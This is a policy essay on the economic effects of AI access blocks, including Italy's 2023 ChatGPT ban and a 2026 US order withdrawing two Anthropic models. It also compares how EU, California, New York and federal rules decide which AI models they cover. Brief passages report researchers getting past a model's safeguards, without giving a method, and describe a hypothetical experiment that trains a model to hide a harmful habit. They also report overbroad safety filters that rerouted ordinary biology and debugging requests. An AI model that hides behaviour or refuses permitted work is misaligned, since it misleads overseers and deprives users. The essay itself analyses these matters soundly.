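The best-known figure comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which followed about 8,000 users of GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a finished software release on a given day, normally about 2.4%, fell by around 50% in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, then recovered. Their total activity on the site did not change significantly. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had spent the two days finding ways around the block, since Italian use of tools that hide a computer's location jumped.

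*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaces their earlier paper and reaches a different conclusion. In a sample of over 36,000 users, Italy's block on ChatGPT had no significant effect on overall output, although Italians closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

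The suggested reason is that ChatGPT gave novices wrong answers that took time to fix. In a test the paper cites, 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. Kreitmeir and Raschky also accept that ChatGPT may have been a distraction.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Italy's block on ChatGPT cut Italian developers' output by 6.4% overall and novices' output by 15.2%. The study tracked code commits (saved changes), proposed changes and new projects over 16 weeks. Novices had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned.

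| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period after the block began | 5 working days | 4 working days | 8 weeks |
| All users | Releases down about 50% for two days, among users with a listed organisation | No significant change in output | Output down 6.4% during the block |
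| Less experienced users | No significant change | Activity up about 10% for two days | Output down 15.2% |
| More experienced users | Fewer releases | Fewer issues closed | No significant change |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short window of the earlier research, because software projects unfold over weeks. But their weekly figures show a 7.9% fall in the first week of the block, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied, so the length of the window can't explain why only one team found a fall. The studies use different comparison countries and define novices differently. One counts the newest quarter of accounts as novices and the other counts roughly the newest half, but neither paper establishes whether this or the choice of countries matters.

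There are also reasons to doubt the 6.4% estimate. Italian output was already falling relative to France and Portugal before the block, though not by a statistically significant amount. The weekly estimates imply a fall of about 4% when compared with only the four weeks before the block. Bonabi and colleagues also report that Italians reviewed and discussed other people's code 9.6% more after ChatGPT came back than before the block. Restoring access should only have returned them to their earlier level, so something else was probably affecting the comparison.

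The true effect on output was probably a few per cent at most. Many programmers could get round the block, and GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, kept working, so these estimates understate the effect that losing all AI tools would have had even then.

### Share prices and analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues studied how Italy's block on ChatGPT affected share prices. They scored industries by how many of their tasks ChatGPT could do or speed up, then compared exposed Italian firms with European firms of similar size and profitability in the same industry. The exposed firms lost about 9% of their value during the block, and small and new firms lost most. Shares in Expert.AI, an Italian company that had just added OpenAI's technology to its product, fell by about 8% on the day the block was announced.

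As a check, the researchers looked at August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt. If exposed firms were simply more sensitive to bad news about Italy, they should have fallen then too, but they did not.

A month without ChatGPT cannot by itself explain a 9% drop in a company's value. If a firm's shares are worth 15 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit would reduce its value by less than 0.6%. Investors must have been reacting to something bigger, perhaps the prospect of more restrictions in Italy. The share prices of exposed firms did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits that explanation but would also fit unrelated problems at Italian technology companies.

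The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly, so the 9% does not measure a loss to Italy. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the block may have protected large established companies from smaller rivals that were using ChatGPT to catch up. If so, part of the loss was a transfer between firms.

The abstract of the published version, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, omits the 9% and focuses on financial analysts. Analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the block than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and their forecasts became less accurate. The drop was larger among analysts whose earlier reports appeared to be written with AI's help. This is the most convincing evidence from the Italian block, because both groups followed the same firms and the same news.

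All of this evidence comes from a time when ChatGPT had been public for four months and most people used it by typing questions into a chat window and copying out the answers. Programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents, and companies build models into their products, so losing access would interrupt far more work. The finding that novices were better off without ChatGPT may not hold for models that make fewer mistakes.

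### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Mythos 5, which has powerful cybersecurity abilities, was available only to vetted partners. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards against malicious use.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. According to Fortune (2026), this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

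Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that officials were worried that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse the models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

The order covered only two models, but whether it applied also depended on the user's nationality. The seller could not observe this, so Americans lost access under an order that did not apply to them. The American suppliers that dropped unlisted Chinese customers did so out of caution, whereas Anthropic had no time to build a system to distinguish customers by nationality.

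Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted partners, according to Schenck's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026).

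The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI agreed, calling the limit a short-term step, and expected a wider release within weeks. Its customers kept the models they already had but got the new one later.

### What stopped, and for whom

The clearest complaint came from about 100 security professionals, who signed an open letter saying that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). The signatories, who include Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, know the work well. However, the letter appeared three days into the suspension and gives their opinion of the harm, not a measurement of it.

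Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Anthropic's foreign staff also lost access to both models, and were without Mythos 5 for two weeks. These accounts show who lost access, but not how much research or product work stopped.

The withdrawal probably caused only modest disruption. Customers had had access to the models for only a few days, so few could have come to depend on them, and they could return to the older Claude models they had been using the week before. A withdrawal after six months would have been much more disruptive, because companies would by then have built products around the models.

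The episode is also harder to study than the Italian block because every country lost access at once, leaving no unaffected country for comparison. Researchers could instead compare firms by exposure, such as the share of their AI work they had moved to Fable 5 before 12 June, but they would have only a few days of earlier data. Firms using other companies' models would be a poor comparison group if some of Anthropic's customers switched to those companies and slowed their service.

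The suspension may have had a longer effect because Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with stricter filters, which sent some ordinary coding requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A blog, Rentier Digital, reports that Fable 5's debugging score on a test called BridgeBench dropped from 86.2 to 25.9. The score fell mostly because the filters rerouted 9 of 12 tasks and the testers scored each of those as zero. Twelve tasks are weak evidence, and a user whose request went to Opus 4.8 would still have got an answer. But the result illustrates how safeguards against hacking can interrupt ordinary software repair, because hacking and debugging both involve looking for faults in code.

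### A filter that was too broad

Anthropic had already done something similar in biology without any government order. It launched Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, because it feared that Fable 5 could help someone make a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the filter caught people asking about their lab results and students learning basic biology.

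An August update cut rerouted requests by about 85%. The filter still catches requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic argues that a precise filter would have taken weeks or months longer to build, which would have delayed the model for everyone else.

Anthropic's filter was too broad in the same way as the 2025 American order that stopped tuberculosis research. But Anthropic could rewrite and retrain it within two months, whereas the Valley fever fungus stayed on the select agent list for years.

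### Uncertainty after the models returned

The June order left companies unsure what else the government might restrict. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. If the new reading stands, it could apply to any company that sells AI to foreigners over the internet or employs foreigners to build it.

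Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that officials had published neither the order nor its reasons, so other developers could not tell whether their own models were at risk. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order.

Limits placed directly on AI may lead to some of the caution seen under other technology rules. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), told developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need to check the nationality of people using AI. A hospital or university that followed this advice would take on compliance work because of an order that wasn't addressed to it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models*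 (2026) describes growing concern among developers and customers about further intervention. Foreign companies could respond by avoiding American models, as satellite makers avoided American parts when they faced similar uncertainty.

### Blocks and duties to test

The Italian and American blocks are weak evidence about the effects of most laws on advanced AI, which require developers to test their models or report on the risks. A block takes the tool away from every user at once, while a duty to test or report adds a cost for the developer, which users notice only if the price rises, the release is late or the developer decides not to sell to them. If testing costs $10 million and the model earns $1 billion, the duty takes 1% of revenue and may change nothing for customers.

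The delayed release of GPT-5.6 is a closer parallel, since a law requiring testing before release could also make customers wait. Europeans have waited for AI products before. Google's Bard chatbot reached the EU in July 2023, months after its first release, and Bonabi and colleagues date the European launch of Anthropic's Claude to May 2024. Privacy law may have contributed to these delays, but companies also launch in stages for commercial reasons. The EU's AI Act cannot have caused either delay, because it had not yet taken effect.

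Tomić and Dragičević tested the AI Act using patents from 2021, the year the Commission proposed it. The EU adopted the act in 2024, so the patents could reflect, at most, inventors' reaction to a draft. A study of investment or product launches would need data from after the act's duties began to apply, and would still have to separate the act's effects from those of the GDPR, which binds many of the same companies.

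The effects of American state laws are hard to measure because a developer usually sells the same model in every state, so one state's testing rule can change the product everywhere. Comparing states with and without such a law would then show no difference, even if the law had delayed the model for the whole country. Researchers would do better to compare developers the law covers with those just outside it, counting the days each model takes to reach the public.

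## How frontier AI laws decide what they cover

A study that compares developers just inside an AI law's coverage with those just outside it depends on how the law defines that coverage. Current laws use three kinds of criteria: how much computing was used to train a model, how much the company earns, and what the model can do. All three are meant to identify *frontier AI models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, but they do so only approximately.

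Coverage most often depends on how much computing was used to train a model. This is measured in *FLOP*, each of which is one arithmetic operation. A model learns by adjusting its parameters as it processes large amounts of data, and its training FLOP is the total number of operations this takes. Laws write these totals as powers of ten, so 10²⁶ is ten times 10²⁵. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a thousand of them running at full speed would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁵.

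### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on *providers*, the companies that put AI models on the European market. Under European Commission guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright.

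The EU AI Act applies heavier duties to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that still applied in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. A provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. An annex lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

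The provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, according to the recitals reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The provider does not need approval before releasing the model.

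Two exemptions protect work in adjacent fields. The act does not apply to models developed solely for science, or to most research and testing before a product reaches the market. Providers that release a model's weights and design under a free licence can skip much of the documentation, though they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. This open-source exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

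Many organisations adapt an existing model by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on their own data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they become providers only if the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and then their duties cover only the change. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that an organisation that does not know the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

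### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. It applies only to models that developers train on broad data for a wide range of tasks (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The FLOP count includes fine-tuning and other later training.

Any developer above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it may not mislead people about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

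A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, has further duties. It must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, comply with it, and publish summaries of its assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The law requires testing only indirectly, because each company chooses its own tests and then has to carry them out.

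New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same two thresholds, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs before they may develop or operate a frontier model in the state (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The statement mostly lists owners and contacts, so filing it is closer to registration than to a safety approval. The act exempts New York colleges and universities doing academic research on AI, while California has no such exemption (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

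Legislators narrowed SB 53 to reduce opposition. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the changes, which include raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping independent audits. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation, so changing the thresholds now takes a new law.

### The federal framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers AI models based on what they can do. The director of the National Security Agency decides which are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of how well they can hack. Their developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The order says it creates no licensing requirement.

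Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. People who attended the briefings told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those abilities or risks. It excludes *open models*, whose weights anyone can download. A source told Axios in September that the government was in effect relying on companies to know when they were making a new frontier model. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the text was still secret in mid-October.

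It is doubtful that developers can really decline, because Anthropic was forced to withdraw its models ten days after the order. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both conclude that the arrangement is licensing in practice.

Officials and company leaders have since added deadlines to a nonbinding accord, including one at the end of December for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

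| | EU AI Act, systemic risk | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Classified hacking test; closed models only |
| Publishing | Summary of training data | Model report; safety framework if large | Same as California | None |
| Reporting | Serious incidents | Incidents within 15 days | Incidents within 72 hours | No public incident reports |
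| Testing | Required | Developer's own tests, if large | Developer's own tests, if large | By the government |
| Waiting | None | None | None, but large developers must file a statement first | Up to 30 days, voluntary on paper |

### Five systems

Guidelines from the European Commission describe two ways to estimate training FLOP. One uses the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds of training × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

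The other uses the model's design. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of words. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about four more, so

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue trains a leading closed, general model for 100 days on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 35% of the peak. The total is 10⁵ chips × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.35, or about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. This is 30 times the European threshold for systemic risk and three times the American states' threshold. The company has all the duties of a large developer. The federal framework probably covers the model too, though only officials with access to the classified test can be certain.

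EvolutionaryScale trained the largest version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, on about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024. That is ten times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model, but ESM3 fails the other half of the EU test because it generates protein sequences and structures. It reaches about 1% of the threshold in California and New York, and it also lacks the generality their laws require. The federal order tests for hacking ability, which a protein model does not have, but the framework leaves "national security risks" undefined, so officials could conceivably read the phrase to include biology.

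Google DeepMind trained its weather forecasting model GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.75 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training therefore used at most 32 chips × 2.42 million seconds × 2.75 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. This is below every threshold in these laws, and GraphCast is not a general-purpose model.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open model on a billion tokens of medical notes. The model has 70 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The hospital's fine-tuning takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. To become a provider under the EU's rule, the hospital would have to use a third of the original amount, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 5,000 times what its fine-tuning took. It could still fall under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, which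 include some medical ones.

California's wording would be less clear if the original model had taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The law counts the original training as well as later changes, so the hospital's version could be a frontier model. However, the law defines a frontier developer as someone who used, or intends to use, enough computing to reach its threshold when training the model. The hospital used a tiny fraction of that amount, so it should have no duties.

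Suppose university researchers fine-tune a small open model to hide a harmful habit, then test whether other researchers can detect it. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is below every threshold. The EU's research exemption would cover the experiment anyway, but New York's would cover it only if the university were in New York.

| System | EU | California and New York | US framework | Revoked 2023 US order |
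|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading general model | Systemic-risk duties | Large-developer duties | Probably covered | Covered |
| Protein model | Outside | Outside | Probably outside | Covered |
| Weather model | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Hospital's adapted model | Not a provider, though medical-use rules may apply | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| University experiment | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

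The last column shows a different choice. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. ESM3's training used ten times that much. Trump revoked the order within hours of returning to office (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). None of the American rules above has a special threshold for biology.

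As written, the current laws cover the leading model but not the neighbouring systems. They could still affect the hospital and the university, because both depend on somebody else releasing a model. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld some of its open models from Europe, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

SB 53 removes one obstacle to outside evaluation by not requiring a developer to publish a model report when it shares a model with outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it. The federal review may create a new obstacle. According to Axios, it limits access to the model for up to 30 days, even for the developer's own employees.

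### What training FLOP misses

Training FLOP is useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can check the estimate against the number of chips and the length of the run. A classified test of hacking ability offers neither advantage. But training FLOP measures only the amount of computation used to train a model, and the relationship between computation and danger keeps changing.

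*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, in about 27 months a company could use 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the amount that triggers California's law.

As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour and a developer achieves 35% of its peak speed, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $16 million to reach. That much compute was enough to produce one of the best models in the world in 2023, but now many companies whose models are well behind the frontier can afford it. So the threshold can be too low for some models and too high for others.

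Second, developers can copy much of a large model's ability into a small one by training the small one on the large model's answers, a technique called *distillation*. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth of the European threshold for systemic risk and about 1% of the American states' threshold. The computing used to train the large model does not appear to count towards the small one under the states' definition, because the small one is a new model, not a modification of the large one.

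New York's legislature saw this problem, and its original RAISE bill defined distillation and covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing (text published by the New York State Senate). The final version adopted California's definition, which does not mention distillation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

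Third, a model can do better when it uses more computation on each task. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A team of AI agents that tries thousands of approaches to one problem might generate 10 billion tokens and use 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The extra computation could let the team find a software flaw it would otherwise miss, but it doesn't add to the model's training FLOP.

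LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) concluded that efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning (training by reward) were undermining the European threshold. The Commission can change the threshold or designate individual models, but LexisNexis doubted that the Commission had the staff to designate models well. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but they take effect only if the legislature acts.

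Sexton's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026) calls training FLOP a workable proxy but argues that definitions should be based on what models can do as the technology changes. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests combining the two approaches. Officials would keep their security tests classified but publish a simple compute or capability screen, updated as models improve, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

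### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper that the law should cover the large companies at the frontier rather than particular models or uses. They suggest a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research, and give $1 billion as an illustrative threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument is that regulation should first reduce the disagreement among experts about how serious the risks are and when they will appear. A regulator learns more by looking at the whole company, because many important facts do not belong to any one model, such as how the company protects its weights from theft, what it does with unreleased models, and whether its staff can raise concerns.

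A trigger based on a company's research spending also avoids the problems with FLOP thresholds. A developer can't escape coverage by distilling a model or using more computing when people run it, because its research spending stays the same. Small developers and universities can tell they aren't covered without calculating anything.

A spending threshold aimed at the largest companies would miss a small company with a dangerous model, such as a start-up that distilled a leading model for a few million dollars. It could also miss foreign developers, because a regulator may be unable to see how much they spend or to make them comply. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not reject model-based rules entirely, so a government could use those rules for such cases.

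A company-based rule could also affect neighbouring work inside the covered company. If the rule applied to all of Google's AI research, for example, the team behind its GraphCast weather model would have to comply, while a university team building the same kind of model would not. California and New York avoid this by combining the triggers. The revenue threshold decides which companies have the heavier duties, but those duties apply only to their frontier models.

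### French firms near 50 employees

The best evidence on how a numerical threshold affects innovation comes from France, where many labour rules apply once a firm reaches 50 employees. For example, the firm must then share profits with its workers and set up a works council to represent them.

Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, matched data on French firms with their patents. The share of firms that innovate generally rises with size, but it drops sharply just below 50 employees, probably because a successful invention would make these firms grow past that regulatory threshold.

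To test this, the researchers looked at how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets, which normally leads a firm to invent more. Firms just below 50 employees responded much less than others. The patents they didn't file were mostly for incremental improvements, perhaps because a major invention is worth the cost of the extra rules.

The researchers then fitted an economic model to the data and estimated that the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduced total innovation in France by about 5.4%. The drop just below 50 employees is visible in the data, but the total depends on the model, since it includes much larger firms that invent less because the rules reduce their profits.

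The result for French firms probably doesn't carry over directly to a $500 million revenue threshold. French firms near 50 employees are numerous and often grow slowly, so staying at 49 for years is a realistic choice. Very few companies can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and those that can usually grow fast. A developer with $300 million in revenue that triples every year would pass $500 million in less than six months, and turning customers away to avoid the duties would cost far more than complying. Extra duties costing $2 million a year, for example, would take 0.4% of revenue at the threshold.

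The affiliate rule could matter more. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue becomes a large developer if a company with $10 billion in revenue takes control of it. This stops a large company from avoiding that status by putting its frontier work into a small subsidiary. It might also make a few small laboratories slightly less attractive to buy, though a buyer of that size could easily afford to comply.

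Staying below a FLOP threshold is much easier. A developer chooses the size of a training run in advance, and using 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10²⁶ usually makes a model only a little worse. Developers may therefore train models just below the threshold, much as Chicago's shops adjusted the thickness of their bags. This would do little harm to innovation, but it would also exempt some models that are almost as capable as the ones the law covers. Counting the models trained just below 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would be a simple test of whether this happens.

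### Too broad or too narrow

The dispute over coverage predates the current laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have made developers of very large models responsible for preventing catastrophic harm, including from some modified versions. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would hurt universities, small companies and open-source developers, because makers would stop releasing open models if they could be punished for what others did with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing instead that it focused on the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

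Critics of broad rules can point to GMO law, which covered harmless gene-edited crops because its trigger was based on technique, and to a rule triggered by a description of experiments, which stopped tuberculosis research. Supporters reply that a FLOP threshold is a much clearer test than either of those, and that the heaviest burdens fall on companies that can afford them. They are right about the current thresholds, since none of the four neighbouring systems above comes close to them. Critics have a stronger case against lower thresholds, such as the 10²³ FLOP threshold in the revoked American order, which would have required EvolutionaryScale to report on a model intended for designing medicines and materials.

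The case against narrow rules is strongest in biology and hacking, where a specialised model could be dangerous without being general or expensive. Because of this risk, EvolutionaryScale left viruses, and organisms on the American select agent list, out of the training data for ESM3's open version. It did so voluntarily, and other developers may not do the same. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state might then need another law.

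The federal exclusion of open models is harder to defend. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that an open model that can hack as well as a closed one is at least as dangerous, since nobody can withdraw it after release. But a voluntary review would not reach Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the review "was never going to be the right tool" for leading Chinese open models such as Kimi K3.

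The exclusion does not satisfy all critics of broad rules either. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source laboratories fear a private framework negotiated with the largest companies will entrench closed models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. A published threshold, even an imperfect one, would answer much of this complaint.

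Several proposals would decide coverage nationally. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wants Congress to write the state laws, including California's, New York's and a bill from Illinois, into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. Developers would then have one set of coverage criteria, but a mistake in those criteria would apply nationwide.

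Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That is a very narrow condition for the most drastic power, and a neighbouring field would hardly ever meet it. Safety advocates objected that the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress, partly because it would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic said was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

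In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry was shaping the rules for its own benefit.

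The proposed wait would apply to using a much stronger model to help build the next one, rather than to a quantity of FLOP. A hospital or weather service could use the new model for its own work without waiting, unless the developer also delayed the public release. But a regulator would have to decide what makes a model "much stronger" and what counts as helping to build the next one. Engineers at an AI company might use the same model to fix a payroll program and write training code on the same day.

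California must revisit its definitions first, with recommendations due by 1 January 2027. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A FLOP threshold does well on all three criteria. The department must also ensure that the definitions still describe the frontier, and a fixed threshold does worst on this requirement.
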